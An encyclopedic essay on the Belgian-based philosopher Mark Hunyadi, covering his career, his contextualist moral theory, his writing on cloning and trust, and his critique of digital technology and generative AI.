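# Mark Hunyadi: career and work of a moral philosopher at UCLouvain

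## Training, academic posts and advisory roles

Mark Hunyadi is a moral and political philosopher who writes in French and teaches at the Catholic University of Louvain (UCLouvain) in Belgium. His earlier books deal with the origin of moral norms and with biotechnology, and his later ones with trust, digital technology and AI. He now campaigns for a universal declaration of the rights of the human mind. He came to AI already critical of contemporary ethics. In a 2021 interview with the French Catholic daily La Croix, *Le Covid nous invite à remettre la confiance au centre*, he argued that today's ethics, politics and institutions exist to defend individual rights and freedoms but give no protection against digital capitalism, which can spread without violating those rights.

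### Geneva, Paris and Frankfurt

Hunyadi was born in Geneva in 1960, according to La Croix. He studied in Geneva, Paris and Frankfurt, worked for two years with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and then took his doctorate in Geneva in 1995, according to *Mark Hunyadi*, a short profile from the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation that tries to spot scientific developments before they reach politics. The time with Habermas matters most for his later work, because he has argued with Habermas and borrowed from him ever since.

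Habermas's discourse ethics is an account of how a moral norm can be right or wrong. It holds that a norm is valid only if everyone whom it affects could accept it as a participant in a free discussion. Suppose a village has one well and a rule that only landowners decide who draws water. The tenants would have good reasons to refuse that rule if they had a say, so it fails the test, however long the village has lived by it. In a free discussion, anyone able to speak may take part, question any claim and bring up any need, and nobody may use threats or rank to silence anyone else. In the stricter version, the participants must also consider the consequences and side effects of everyone's obeying the norm, and all of them must be able to accept those too.

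Immanuel Kant asked each person to check, alone, whether they could will their own rule of action as a law for everybody. Habermas moves this check into a conversation, because one person is a poor judge of what others can live with. People bring norms from the lives they already lead, and the discussion sorts them. Ndayambaje (2014), in *L'apprentissage participatif comme voie de validation normative*, a doctoral thesis that Hunyadi supervised at Louvain, described the aim as escaping both abstract universalism and self-contradictory relativism, and refuting the sceptic. Habermas answers the sceptic that anyone who argues in earnest, even against morality, already treats the others as people to convince and not to coerce, and so relies on the rules he claims to reject. A common reply is that this applies to people while they are arguing, and shows rather little about what they owe each other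 the rest of the time.

Hunyadi disagrees with Habermas about where the standard comes from. Habermas wants one that is not tied to any particular society. Hunyadi, a contextualist, holds that moral norms and the means of criticising them come from the social context people live in.

He also draws on critical theory, the tradition of the philosophers and social scientists who gathered around Frankfurt's Institute for Social Research from the 1920s on. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno were its leading early figures, Habermas belongs to the next generation, and Axel Honneth to the one after that. A critical theory in their sense both explains and criticises a society, aiming to free people from harmful arrangements that they may take for natural.

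Hunyadi (2015), in *Les limites politiques de la philosophie sociale*, credited Habermas with keeping alive, throughout his social and political philosophy, the critical impulse to search for social pathologies. These go well beyond the questions of fair distribution that occupy political liberalism today. He quoted Honneth, who held that a society can fail by moral standards in ways other than violating principles of justice. For example, if work became so hectic that hardly anyone had time for friends, a critical theorist would say that something had gone wrong, but a theory of justice would give little reason to object, because nobody's rights would have suffered and everyone might still have a fair share of money and leisure.

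Hunyadi's complaint about digital capitalism in La Croix has the same form, with technology in the place of work. La Croix accordingly placed him among the heirs of the Frankfurt School and described his work as a critique of contemporary liberalism. But in the same interview he also criticised his teacher, saying that the great theorists of social order, "from Hobbes to Habermas", had written little or nothing about trust, which he considers basic to any relation with the world. He thought philosophers had concentrated on the sovereign will of the individual, and that from this angle trusting someone looks like a risk to one's own plans.

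### Laval and Louvain

From 2004 to 2007 Hunyadi taught in Quebec, where Laval University employed him as a professor of moral and applied philosophy. He then moved to Louvain, and a 2009 article of his lists that affiliation. His employer, UCLouvain, is the French-speaking university in Louvain-la-Neuve, which is separate from the Dutch-speaking KU Leuven. GESDA shortens UCLouvain to "UCL", and some English pages about Hunyadi call it the Catholic University of Leuven.

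Hunyadi belongs to UCLouvain's Institut supérieur de philosophie, a research community of almost 150 people. In June 2026 the institute's staff page, *Les membres de l'ISP*, listed him as a professor in the field of "Political philosophy, ethics". La Croix and GESDA describe him as a professor of social, moral and political philosophy. UCLouvain does not call his post a chair, though the institute has chairs, including the Hoover Chair in economic and social ethics.

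In 2010 Hunyadi founded Europè, a research centre at Louvain that studies the basis of social criticism, not the European Union. The Institut supérieur de philosophie's *Rapport d'activités 2020* explains the name by analogy. Europe has always been an idea that the actual continent, with its politics, culture and geography, only partly lives up to, and moral and political philosophy works in a similar gap between what is and what could be. The centre asks by what right and on what principles anyone criticises a society, whether the standards have to be universal or can rest on a view of what human beings are like, and how much they owe to reason, to history or to the particular place. These are the questions one would expect from someone who came out of Frankfurt with doubts about universal procedures. The centre pursues them through reading groups, workshops, study days and publications.

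By 2020 Hunyadi was no longer running the centre. Nathalie Frogneux, who works on philosophical anthropology and the philosopher Hans Jonas, headed a team of 15, according to the Institut supérieur de philosophie, and Hunyadi was one of its academic members. The seminars in the centre's programme that year were about the environment, with topics including tipping points, energy, the possible collapse of societies and whether going "paperless" saves anything.

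In 2020 Hunyadi was still working in bioethics alongside his criticism of digital technology. At the end of February he gave the opening lecture and two seminars for a new postdoctoral programme in bioethics at the Universidad El Bosque in Bogotá. In September he opened the academic year at the University of Geneva's Institute for Global Studies with a lecture on globalisation and the mind. He also published his book on trust, *Au début est la confiance*, and an article on the idea of a right to an open future, which is best known from debates about how far parents may settle their children's lives in advance. Throughout the academic year he helped to run a seminar in Paris called "Calcul et confiance" (calculation and trust).

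### Advisory work and the Paris chair

Several of Hunyadi's other posts have brought him into contact with engineers and companies. At UCLouvain he belongs to Louvain Bionics, a research centre that GESDA describes as working on the interface between robotics and medicine. This is close to the subject of his book on posthumanism, the story that humans will or should be improved by merging with machines, since a robotic limb or an implant joins a patient's body to a machine.

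He also sits on a joint ethics committee of four French public research institutes: INRAE, CIRAD, Ifremer and IRD, which work on farming and food, the environment, the sea and the development of poorer countries. According to CIRAD's *New President and Vice-President Ethics in Common Committee* (2024), the committee considers ethical questions raised by research in these fields, in France and overseas, especially those about the relations between science and society. Hunyadi was one of eight members who contributed to its seventeenth opinion, Akrich and Bret's *Les sciences et recherches participatives* (2025), on research in which people who are not professional scientists take part.

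Hunyadi's post most closely related to AI is in Paris, where he is an associate professor with the Chair on Values and Policies of Personal Information (VP-IP) at the Institut Mines-Télécom, a French group of engineering and management schools. The chair is a research programme with a staff and outside partners, not a professorship. Its *Research Team* page also lists him as a guest professor at the EHESS, the Paris graduate school for the social sciences.

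The institute launched the programme in April 2013 to help companies, citizens and public authorities think about how organisations collect, use and share personal information, including data from smartphones and smart meters. Claire Levallois-Barth, a lawyer, coordinates it and runs it with a computer scientist, an economist and a philosopher. According to the VP-IP Chair's *Research* page, the agenda covers the law on personal data, the security of the systems that hold them, the economics of sharing them and the consequences for society. Its questions include who controls the data, how firms create value from them and how new digital services can establish trust, which the programme links to preserving human freedom, autonomy and accountability.

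Hunyadi's work on trust suited the chair. He had published his critique of modern ways of life in 2015 and his book on posthumanism in 2018, and by 2020 he was helping to run the Paris seminar, a year before UCLouvain and the chair set up a formal partnership. These dates don't establish whether the chair turned him towards digital technology, but more probably he was already interested in it and the chair gave him colleagues who knew how the systems worked.

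It also brought him close to the companies. The founding partners were the state printing company Imprimerie Nationale, the bank BNP Paribas and the software firm Dassault Systèmes, and the French data protection authority collaborates with the programme. According to the VP-IP Chair's *Partners* page, the telecoms company Orange joined in 2014, and later sponsors included the luxury group LVMH and the search engine Qwant. Hunyadi is also a member of Orange's ethics committee.

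Hunyadi, a critic of digital capitalism, has done part of his work in a programme that a telecoms operator, a bank and a software firm have supported. Their support does not seem to have softened his criticism. In August 2021, when BNP Paribas and Dassault Systèmes were still sponsors, he told La Croix that digital capitalism was the proper target of criticism, and that society needed but lacked a political institution strong enough to face the big American platforms.

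On 6 May 2025, Hunyadi was the discussant at the chair's webinar on Francis Jutand's *L'IA des Lumières* (2025), a report on the ethical development of AI. Jutand is a former deputy director of the Institut Mines-Télécom and a former scientific director at Orange, and his approach is more industrial than Hunyadi's. He sees France and Europe as near-vassals of foreign technology companies in areas ranging from advanced chips to cloud services, and wants them to pool their research, data and skills. He also fears people who use AI to dominate others more than an AI that dominates everyone.

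Yet Jutand's ethics extends well beyond industrial policy to privacy, individuals' use of AI, society's trust in companies and regulators, and the long-term effects of digital infrastructure on a civilisation. The questions he left open for further work included addiction to personal AI agents and a new kind of "encirclement" of the human mind as more of what people do passes through digital intermediaries. The short reading list beside those questions began with Hunyadi's 2023 book *Faire confiance à la confiance*. Outside the chair, Jutand is also a member of the ethics and scientific committee of Rise for the Mind, the campaign for Hunyadi's declaration, according to the campaign's *Our Teams* page.

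## Ethics from context, and the books on biotechnology

Before he wrote about digital technology, Hunyadi asked what people can argue from in moral questions if neither God nor human nature nor a universal law of reason settles what is right. The list of his books in *Le Second Âge de l'individu* (2023) begins with *La vertu du conflit* (1995) and *L'art de l'exclusion* (2000), a critique of the American philosopher Michael Walzer, who ties justice to what the members of each society already understand by it. Hunyadi sketched his own answer in a book on cloning, *Je est un clone* (Seuil, 2004). He gave a more systematic account in *Morale contextuelle* (Presses de l'Université Laval, 2008) and developed it further in *L'homme en contexte* (Éditions du Cerf, 2012).

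### The Objective Moral Context

In 1998 James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, told an audience in Los Angeles that it was absurd to call the human genome sacred and that he would rather speak of human needs than rights. Hunyadi (2004), in *Je est un clone*, an article with the same title as the book, replied that having a need does not show that anyone ought to satisfy it. But he thought Watson had exposed a real difficulty for people who believe neither in God nor in moral facts written into nature. Many of them still want to say that certain experiments are wrong, and it is not obvious what they can appeal to.

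In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan holds that if God does not exist, everything is permitted. Hunyadi thinks this is a false choice that even secular philosophers have accepted when they look for an unshakeable foundation in reason or in nature. In his view, everyone begins to reason about morality with the laws, customs, stories, hopes, prohibitions and memories of past crimes they grew up among.

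He calls the whole collection the Objective Moral Context. It is "objective" in the sense that nobody can opt out of it or rearrange it at will, any more than people can step outside their language. He does not mean that it is the same for everyone. It also resists change. A government that tried to abolish women's right to vote or bring back slavery by decree would first have to overturn most people's moral bearings. Hunyadi considers this resistance a better protection against arbitrary conduct than any philosophical proof. That seems too hopeful, because the German government stripped Jews of their citizenship in 1935, only two years after Hitler came to power.

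Hunyadi argues that the context includes both current customs and counterfactual resources, which are ideas of what ought to be or could be, such as justice. People set these ideas against what is the case, so reasoning from the context need not be conformism. *La force oubliée de l'imagination morale* (Hunyadi, 2009) adds examples from history. People still invoke human rights, a legacy of the past, against governments that violate them. Nazi eugenics is no longer a live option, but it comes up constantly in debates about cloning because it shows what people do not want to see again.

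A critic therefore needs no universal law from outside society, because the means of criticising it already lie within it. Hunyadi does not reject universal principles and accepts that people today understand themselves in universalist terms, but he regards this self-understanding as a historical inheritance. It has authority because it shapes how they see themselves and others, regardless of any proofs philosophers supply afterwards. People can correct it, but only with other resources from the same context. He calls this strong contextualism, in contrast to the weaker view that history matters only in interpreting or applying a principle.

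Suppose a widow can no longer live alone, and her two sons assume that their sister will cut her working hours to look after her, as daughters do in most of the families they know. The sister can object without appealing to a law valid for all rational beings. She can point out that her brothers believe in equal treatment at work and teach it to their own daughters. She can also remind them of an aunt who nursed her parents for twenty years and ended up without a pension. The ideal of equality and the warning from the aunt's life come from the same world as the custom, and the brothers can't dismiss them without giving up part of how they see themselves. But the brothers can appeal to filial duty, or to their mother's wish to have her daughter near. Hunyadi's account explains why both sides have arguments, but it is less clear how they can find out who is right.

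Under Habermas's test, they would ask whether all of them, the mother included, could accept the arrangement. Hunyadi could agree that they should all have a say, but he would treat that demand as part of what the family has inherited, not as a standard beyond every context. Salas Astrain (2019), in *Contexto, justicia y universalidad en la filosofía política actual*, quoted Hunyadi's diagnosis of the dispute. Hunyadi holds that Habermas and the American contextualist Richard Rorty share the same poor notion of context, because both more or less equate it with an existing form of life. A critic would have to get outside a context that contained nothing more, but Hunyadi thinks context also includes ideals, warnings and half-forgotten alternatives, so he sees no need for the critic to leave it.

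### Mobilising imagination

People also have to find the right resource at the right moment, and Hunyadi says they do this through a particular kind of imagination. He took the idea from a passing remark in the first volume of *Ideas* by Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. Husserl was explaining why geometers rely far more on imagination than on perception. By varying a triangle freely in the mind, for instance, they find that its size and angles can change but that it must keep three sides. Husserl added that people do this work better if they first feed their imagination with examples from history, art and especially poetry, which are richer than what they would invent alone. Hunyadi calls this gathering of existing examples "mobilising imagination", to distinguish it from the free variation it feeds and from the artist's creation of something new.

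He finds that Paul Ricoeur, the French philosopher whose work is the subject of the 2009 article, left it out. For Ricoeur, memory is directed at what no longer exists, and imagination at what is unreal, such as fiction, the possible and utopia. Imagination still matters to Ricoeur's ethics, since a novel lets readers try out other lives and then see their own differently. But the division leaves no room for someone who says that Socrates, Cato and Seneca were virtuous public men compared with today's elites. Socrates really lived, so he isn't fictional, but the speaker isn't trying to remember him either. Hunyadi contrasts this with trying to recall the name of his landlady from his student days, which succeeds when he recognises the name. Bringing up Socrates succeeds if the comparison changes how people see the present.

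A contextual ethics needs this kind of imagination because most of its resources lie in the past. If people could only remember the past, Hunyadi argues, it would be a collection of images from a vanished time and could not support any judgement about today. The aunt in the family quarrel would be a sad memory rather than an argument. He thinks Ricoeur's oversight goes together with a low opinion of context, which enters Ricoeur's ethics only at the end, when someone has to apply the principles. He writes that Ricoeur summons past authors as a judge summons witnesses, and he finds the oversight ironic because he knows of no philosopher who used mobilising imagination more.

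The comparison with a judge makes mobilising imagination seem a little more impartial than it is. A judge is supposed to hear both sides, but by Hunyadi's own account, what counts as relevant depends on the interest of the person doing the mobilising. A demagogue who contrasts a corrupt present with a glorious past also uses mobilising imagination, and may well make the present look different.

### The point of view of the person who acts

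In *L'homme en contexte*, Hunyadi turned his claim about moral reasoning into one about human beings. According to Salas Astrain, the book mainly aims to show that people are in a context throughout their lives. Hunyadi also became more careful about what his contextualism offered. An article first published in French in 2015, and later in Spanish as *La aproximación contextualista de la moral* (2022), describes it in ten points as an approach to morality, not a normative theory, because it supplies no principle that directly guides action. The approach starts from people's own moral experience and always leads back to their identity, which has a factual and a counterfactual side.

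The fullest illustration is an essay on the Belgian philosopher Jean Ladrière, *L'éthique dans l'univers de la contextualité* (2017). Hunyadi worked backwards through Ladrière's system to find where it loses the context. Actions and decisions clearly belong to a situation. Norms still partly belong to it, since someone must judge which norm fits. But norms draw their force from principles, and behind the principles Ladrière puts a deep striving towards a fully realised humanity, which consciousness is supposed to find in itself. Hunyadi objects that consciousness may always lack something, but can learn what it lacks only from the world it lives in. He suspects Ladrière of adopting a secular version of God's point of view and deciding for people what is ethical about their actions.

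Ladrière also feared that technology creates an artificial world in which conscience loses the natural certainties it needs to judge. Hunyadi was less worried, preferring Hannah Arendt's view that people adapted to an environment of machines as soon as they invented them. A year later, however, he published a critique of posthumanism.

### Cloning and the genetic lottery

*Je est un clone* already centred on the first person. Its title ("I is a clone") plays on the poet Arthur Rimbaud's "I is another". Hunyadi complained in the article that journalists kept asking him for the ethical view of cloning, when there are as many views as there are ethical theories. He wanted to know instead how cloning affects ethics. The atomic bomb had made the old concepts of military strategy useless, and he expected cloning to force a similar revision of moral concepts, above all autonomy.

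He chose autonomy because it is one of the main resources in today's moral context. He grants that, in a formal sense, a clone would have as much autonomy as anyone else. Nobody chooses their own genes, and genes condition a life without determining it. Identical twins share the same genes and still run their own lives.

Somebody else would have chosen the clone's genes. The parents would have wanted a copy of a particular person, probably one of themselves, and the clone would know this and see it in the mirror. Hunyadi calls this knowledge an ontological burden, meaning that it weighs on the clone's being. Twins are just as alike but do not carry this burden, because no one planned either of them as a copy of the other. Clones who failed might resent their makers, and those who succeeded might feel that the success was not their own. The law could give clones full rights and punish discrimination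 against them, but it describes people in the third person, and the burden exists only in the first person. Scientists who promise that a clone would develop its own personality therefore miss the point, in his view.

Hunyadi concludes that autonomy depends on what he calls the otherness of the self, the feeling of being someone other than everyone else. Philosophers had no reason to notice this before, because the genetic lottery had always guaranteed that feeling. Here he uses his contextual method, in which he takes a concept from the moral context, applies it to a new case and revises it as a result.

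It is weaker as an argument against cloning, because it rests on a prediction about how clones would feel, which Hunyadi supports mostly by asking readers to imagine it. Some clones might not mind, and some children who are not clones carry a similar burden, such as those whose parents had them to replace a dead sibling. Hunyadi treats cloning differently because it intervenes in the most basic material of a person, but he has already granted that this material does not determine what the person becomes.

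Goffi (2005), reviewing the book in *Mark Hunyadi, Je est un clone*, asked whether its argument proves too much. If interfering with someone's genes is what harms them, then preventing a hereditary disease before birth would also be wrong. Hunyadi answers that medicine restores capacities that count as normal, whereas enhancement adds a quality that others wish to see in a person. He admits that "disease" is a vague concept, but people widely agree that some conditions are terrible and that anyone who had one would want to be rid of it. He therefore accepts genetic treatment of such conditions but rejects genetic enhancement. Goffi notes that Habermas had reached similar conclusions, but Hunyadi criticized Habermas for lacking a notion of context with enough inertia to resist the use of human life as a mere instrument.

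Embryonic stem cells need a different argument, because an embryo that researchers will destroy never becomes a person with a point of view. Hunyadi starts from the rule against treating human beings merely as means. He notes that defenders of the research work hard to show that an early embryo is only a heap of cells, and he takes this as a sign that they accept the rule too. He then raises the objection that society already tolerates abortion and the destruction of surplus embryos from fertility treatment. To make these elements of the context consistent, he would let researchers take stem cells from embryos that are going to be destroyed anyway, but not produce embryos for the purpose.

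This is a sensible compromise, and he reaches it without any theory of when a person begins. But he could also have restored consistency by using the rule to condemn the destruction of surplus embryos. He says society tolerates this destruction "for good reasons", but the article does not explain what makes them good.

An appendix to the book deals with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty about a danger is no excuse for doing nothing. Hunyadi uses it to show that the moral context can produce new norms. Goffi thought Hunyadi had misread the principle, because one of his examples is a risk with an extremely low probability, while the principle's usual defenders mean risks whose probability nobody can determine.

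### Duty and relativism

More generally, Goffi complained that the Objective Moral Context remained vague. Hunyadi described it through a string of metaphors and sometimes wrote as if it were an agent that accepts some practices and refuses others. Goffi also asked what place dissidents have in it, especially in multicultural societies, and how to distinguish between people who break with it and people who deeply reform it. In the family quarrel, the brothers could call their sister selfish and she could call herself a reformer, and both sides would be drawing on the context.

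In 2004, Hunyadi conceded that his case against cloning holds only if people want to preserve autonomy. In a few decades or centuries, he wrote, people may care more about how well individuals perform the tasks they are meant for. His argument would then have only archaeological value, and he thought moral philosophers had to accept this.

The most direct challenge came from the philosopher Jean-Marc Ferry, who had supervised Hunyadi's doctoral thesis, according to Salas Astrain, and later wrote a book on health with him. In *Trop brève note à propos du « contextualisme critique » de Mark Hunyadi*, Ferry (2019) granted that the theory was neither relativist nor reductionist, so he expected it to be a true moral theory, able to account for duty. He argued that context is essential for explaining how norms arise but cannot be central to justifying their validity. A history of the family would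 explain why the brothers expect their sister to give up her work, and why she resents it, but not whether the expectation is fair.

In *Réponse à Jean-Marc Ferry*, a three-page answer in the same issue of the *Revue d'éthique et de théologie morale*, Hunyadi (2019) wrote that people's relation to truth is not so much universal as differential. This presumably means that they judge claims against one another rather than against a standard above them all. He added that the difference between explaining a norm and justifying it has to do with the identity of the people concerned.

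The appeal to identity explains duty fairly well. A woman who thinks of herself as honest feels bound to tell the truth without needing a universal law. The appeal is a weaker answer to relativism, because people with a different identity would have different duties. If a society had come to value performance over autonomy, Hunyadi could condemn its cloning programme from within his own context, but he would struggle to show its members that they were mistaken. His best reply would be his own point that forgotten meanings remain in the context and that imagination can recover them. A dissident in that society could revive the old argument about autonomy, though the theory does not guarantee that anyone else would find it convincing.

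## From ways of life to digital technology and AI

In his books on biotechnology, Hunyadi asked how new techniques affect moral concepts such as autonomy. From 2015 he asked how societies come to live in ways that hardly anyone chose, and why their ethics addresses this so little. Digital technology became his main example.

### Ways of life and posthumanism

*La Tyrannie des modes de vie* (2015) deals with ways of life, the patterns of behaviour that a society expects of everyone and that no individual chose. Hunyadi objects that liberal ethics leaves them untouched because it is concerned only with wrongs that somebody does to somebody else. He called this kind of ethics "small ethics". In *Faire confiance à la confiance* (2023), he explained that he meant it was not global, rather than that it was unimportant.

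Hunyadi's *Déclaration universelle des droits de l'esprit humain* (2024) illustrates the point with email and messaging services, which accustomed people to quick answers until a late reply came to seem rude and everyone could demand speed of everyone else. This happened without anyone wronging anyone else or voting for the change. A legal right to disconnect from work helps employees in the evening, but it does nothing about the friends, schools and banks that also expect an answer.

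*Le Temps du posthumanisme* (2018) applied this kind of criticism to the posthumanist story of a merger with machines. In Hunyadi's later summary, the story has an old intellectual source. Once people stop believing that living things have a purpose, they see only functions, which engineers can boost or combine with machines. In the 2024 book, Hunyadi added a commercial source, saying that the digital companies themselves put the story on the market. People who think they are obsolete and the merger is inevitable will not ask whether they want it.

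Hunyadi's argument about cloning depended on how a clone would feel, whereas here he attributes the harm to the belief itself, whether or not anyone ever becomes a cyborg. But he does not show how many people hold this belief, and many people must have bought a smartphone without having heard of posthumanism.

### Trust as a bet

Hunyadi's later books rest on a theory of trust, which he set out in *Au début est la confiance* (Hunyadi, 2020) and shortened in the 2023 book. He uses it to criticize a picture of the individual that he traces to the nominalists of the fourteenth century, above all William of Ockham. They held that only individual things exist, that general terms such as "humanity" are just names, and that nothing limited God's will, not even what is good.

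In Hunyadi's account, modern thinkers gave human beings a will on the same model, free to set its own ends, and then used the contract to explain how such people could live together. But someone who signs a contract for his own advantage may break it for the same reason, so every partner is a risk. Hobbes wanted an all-powerful state to contain that risk, and companies use stock options, loyalty cards and customer ratings to do the same. Hunyadi even reads Margaret Thatcher's remark that "there is no such thing as society" as a nominalist manifesto. This stretches a medieval doctrine a long way, but his definition of trust doesn't depend on the history.

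Hunyadi defines trust as a bet on expected behaviour. His favourite example is a driver on an ordinary road. She knows nothing about the oncoming driver, who may be drunk, suicidal or on the phone, but she has to act as though he will stay in his lane. If she seriously doubted it, she would stop. She trusts him by driving on, not just by believing that he will keep to his side or calculating a one-in-a-thousand chance that he won't. She also trusts her car, the bridge and the rules of the road. Trust therefore extends well beyond relations between people, and her will, however free, depends on things it does not control.

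Most of this trust is unconscious. Hunyadi revives an old French word for it, *fiance*, and notes that people discover it when it fails, such as when a chair collapses during a dinner party.

Hunyadi thinks economists confuse trust with one of the motives for it. They ask how to reduce the risk of dealing with opportunists. An employer may hire the wrong person, which they call adverse selection, or may not know how someone will behave once hired, which they call moral hazard. The economist Oliver Williamson called arrangements that reduce such risks "contractual safeguards". Hunyadi replies that calculating a risk is not the same as taking it. Calculation may lead someone to act, but so may habit, affection, a promise or an advertisement. He also argues that promises and contracts cannot be the origin of trust, because nobody could make one without already knowing that people can expect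 things of each other.

His strongest point is the one about promises. His point about calculation is weaker than he thinks, since an economist's model of choice also covers what people do, not only what they predict. His own definition has trouble with people who act despite their doubts. Someone escaping a fire may run across a bridge that she expects to collapse. She bets on the bridge, but it would be odd to say that she trusts it. Hunyadi also rejects as too narrow the philosopher Annette Baier's view that the mark of real trust is vulnerability to another person. Yet her view makes it easier to explain why a friend can betray someone and an alarm clock can't.

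### Security in place of trust

Hunyadi compares the modern individual to a pilot in a cockpit, who steers by the data on his instruments and contacts other people when he needs something from them. Hunyadi chose the image before the pandemic and found in 2020 that lockdown had made it literal. The pilot's independence is partly an illusion, since a real pilot relies on the control tower and on what engineers have learned about flight.

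Digital services feed this individualism by letting people satisfy one wish after another with little effort. They use ratings, recommendations and tracking to make satisfaction as certain as possible. Hunyadi calls their attraction "libidinal", in the old, broad sense of desire. He was amazed that people went on posting their private lives on Facebook after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. It seemed to him that the legal subject, who has rights and cares about them, was giving way to a "libidinal subject" who wants satisfaction now. He had used the phrase in the title of a 2019 article in the magazine *Esprit*. He also draws on Herbert Marcuse, a member of the Frankfurt School, who argued that consumer societies tame people by satisfying them, because satisfied people have little reason to want different institutions.

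When a system guarantees the result, people need less trust. Bitcoin's designers wanted payments that would work without trust in banks. Thousands of computers check each transaction, which makes fraud too expensive to be worth it. Users still have to trust the system as a whole, just as buyers on a sales platform rely more on the platform than on the seller. Hunyadi calls this reduced need for trust a tendency of the rate of trust to fall, echoing Marx on the rate of profit. He does not mean that people have become more suspicious.

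Data-protection labels are a good test case for the theory. Claire Levallois-Barth of the Paris chair edited a report on them for the Institut Mines-Télécom in January 2018, and Hunyadi cites it for the finding that French legislation does not define trust. He lists labels among the things that can move someone to act.

A woman who wants to record her sleep might find two apps, one with a label certifying that the company handles personal data properly. On Hunyadi's theory, the label gives her a reason to trust, and she trusts when she installs the app and wears the sensor overnight. She knows nobody at the company, so she bets that the certifier has sound rules and applies them, as people do with a court or a central bank. If every app carried a reliable label, she would no longer have to judge companies, and security would have replaced trust. The label would still cover only the handling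 of her data, not whether she needs a machine to tell her how she slept.

Most people would still call the label an improvement, and Hunyadi's own account of institutions partly supports this view. He praises institutions for making expectations stable and sparing people the effort of checking everything themselves, and digital services do both. He can still distinguish the two by who makes the rules, since citizens can campaign to change a law, while programmers working for companies decide what an app expects of its users. His objection would then be more to unaccountable power than to security, and democratic control of the platforms would address much of it.

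### A technology of the mind

In *Le Second Âge de l'individu* (2023), subtitled "for a new emancipation", Hunyadi replaced the term "small ethics" with "ethics of rights" because he thought human rights deserved a less disparaging name. He also refers readers to this book, among others, for the case for a new institution that could act on the same scale as the big digital companies. The 2024 book explains what the institution would protect.

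There Hunyadi calls digital technology a technology of the mind because it does work that minds used to do, such as calculating and now writing, and, more importantly to him, because it changes how people relate to the world. They find their way by GPS, meet friends on social networks, deal with the tax office through a website and even check on their own bodies with a watch. He concedes that this description is no truer than calling digital technology a universal tool for processing information, but he prefers it because it brings out what is most at stake.

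Users must conform to the system before they can do anything with it. They have to buy a device, take out a subscription, create an account and a password, fill in boxes that somebody else designed and click in the right place. Hunyadi admits that people have had to adapt to every tool since the stone axe, but no earlier tool stood between them and nearly everything else. He infers that digital technology tames individual reason, and that any departure from the prescribed steps comes to look irrational. This inference is too hasty, because people who fill in a badly designed online form often know that it is badly designed and complain about it.

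He also wonders why the public listens to technology entrepreneurs on the future of humanity, a subject on which they have no special competence. He answers with what he calls the syllogism of Silicon:

1. Technology has never had such a hold on human life.
2. Its sudden growth has gone together with that of capitalism, so the market now guides innovation.
3. Private technology giants therefore set the agenda for the human condition.

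Hunyadi thinks this describes the present situation, though he does not defend it as logic. He also thinks it becomes truer the more people believe it. Even as a description, it leaves out governments, which he himself notes are digitising their citizens' lives with vaccination certificates and the planned European digital identity wallet.

### Generative AI

In the *Discourse on Method*, René Descartes imagined a machine that looked exactly like a human being. It might utter a few words, but people could tell it was a machine because it could not understand what they said and answer sensibly. Hunyadi holds that applications such as ChatGPT have crossed this barrier, but in the reverse of the way Descartes expected, since a machine that looks nothing like a human being now performs as well as one, and in many respects better. He adds that ChatGPT easily passes the test Alan Turing proposed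 in 1950, in which a machine must give answers indistinguishable from a person's.

Hunyadi distinguishes AI from human intelligence, which he thinks lies in asking good questions. This requires a relation to the counterfactual, the same capacity that, in his early ethics, allowed people to criticise their own society. Even a cook making an omelette has a better or worse omelette in mind. AI, he says, can by design process only what is given, however much data it has.

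In 2023 Hunyadi asked how calculation could deal with a claim about what would have happened to Europe if the Americans had not landed. This is the weakest part of his account, because chess programs evaluate positions that are not on the board and mostly never will be, and chatbots now discuss such historical claims competently. His point that people set the goals is stronger, since someone has to decide that the thermostat should keep the room at 19 degrees. But AI agents now choose many intermediate goals, so this difference between people and machines is becoming one of degree.

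Hunyadi writes that AI could open up possibilities that nobody yet suspects and help the mind flourish as never before. He does not see this happening, because companies and governments mostly use AI for economic growth or to rationalise the organisation of society.

Hunyadi also fears that minds will grow lazy. ChatGPT spares its users the work of writing a text, and he compares a mind used to instant satisfaction to a muscle that has rested too long. This applies to respectable satisfactions too, such as a researcher's pleasure in finding any article within a few clicks. He cites a French survey of 21,000 people that linked screen addiction to isolation, poor sleep and lapses of attention. These are real harms, but they do not show that people have become less able to imagine a different world.

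### Whether existing rights protect the mind

Hunyadi bases his case for a new declaration on an argument he made in 2023, that automatic processes could take over the whole life of the mind while fully respecting the principles of the ethics of rights. Since no charter or law would give anyone grounds to object, he concludes that something other than individual rights has to protect the mind. He finds the European Union's 2023 declaration on digital rights and principles limited in the same way. The EU promises a digital transition centred on human beings, but it protects them as users and does not address whether they should have to be connected.

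This is plausible as a claim about what is possible. A person may read and accept every privacy policy, then let apps choose their route, music, news and partner. If they become less curious as a result, nobody has wronged them and they have no legal claim against anyone.

It is not a good description of digital life today. Hunyadi himself writes that mass data collection abolishes the idea of a private life, and he lists the human rights texts that make privacy a right. He could reply that users consent, and that the EU's data protection law endorses the business model by regulating it. But a defender of rights would say consent means little when people have no real alternative, and would ask for stricter enforcement.

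Hunyadi also understates how much the law protects the mind. He writes that societies protect the integrity of the body but have simply forgotten the integrity of the mind. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to mental as well as physical integrity, human rights treaties protect freedom of thought, and Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity.

Hunyadi's best answer is his distinction between privacy and mental intimacy. Privacy covers what a person would rather hide, while mental intimacy is the particular way someone experiences the world, which contains nothing to hide. Existing rights can stop an intruder, but they offer little protection against a slow change in habits that everyone has accepted.

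He goes further and blames the ethics of rights for the change, because it permits whatever harms no one in particular. But he also observes that digital technology has spread in the same way in China and Russia as in liberal democracies. If it spreads just as well where governments care little for individual rights, respect for those rights can hardly be the main cause. This objection does not affect his more modest claim that such rights are not enough.

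### The seabed and the proposed declaration

Hunyadi's model for protecting the mind comes from the law of the sea. In 1982 a United Nations conference in Montego Bay, Jamaica, adopted a convention that made the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of humanity. Nobody owns it, and anyone who wants to explore or mine it needs authorisation from the International Seabed Authority. The convention also provides for sharing some of the profits with developing countries. Hunyadi admires the arrangement because it puts what needs protection above the wishes of individual states.

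He also knows the Authority's faults. It has to both protect the seabed and license the mining that damages it, and he thinks industry has gained too much influence there. He argues that the mind would not raise the same conflict, because extracting data weakens a mind rather than destroying it, and timely measures could reverse this. He does not want to seal minds off from outside influence, since they develop by taking in what is around them.

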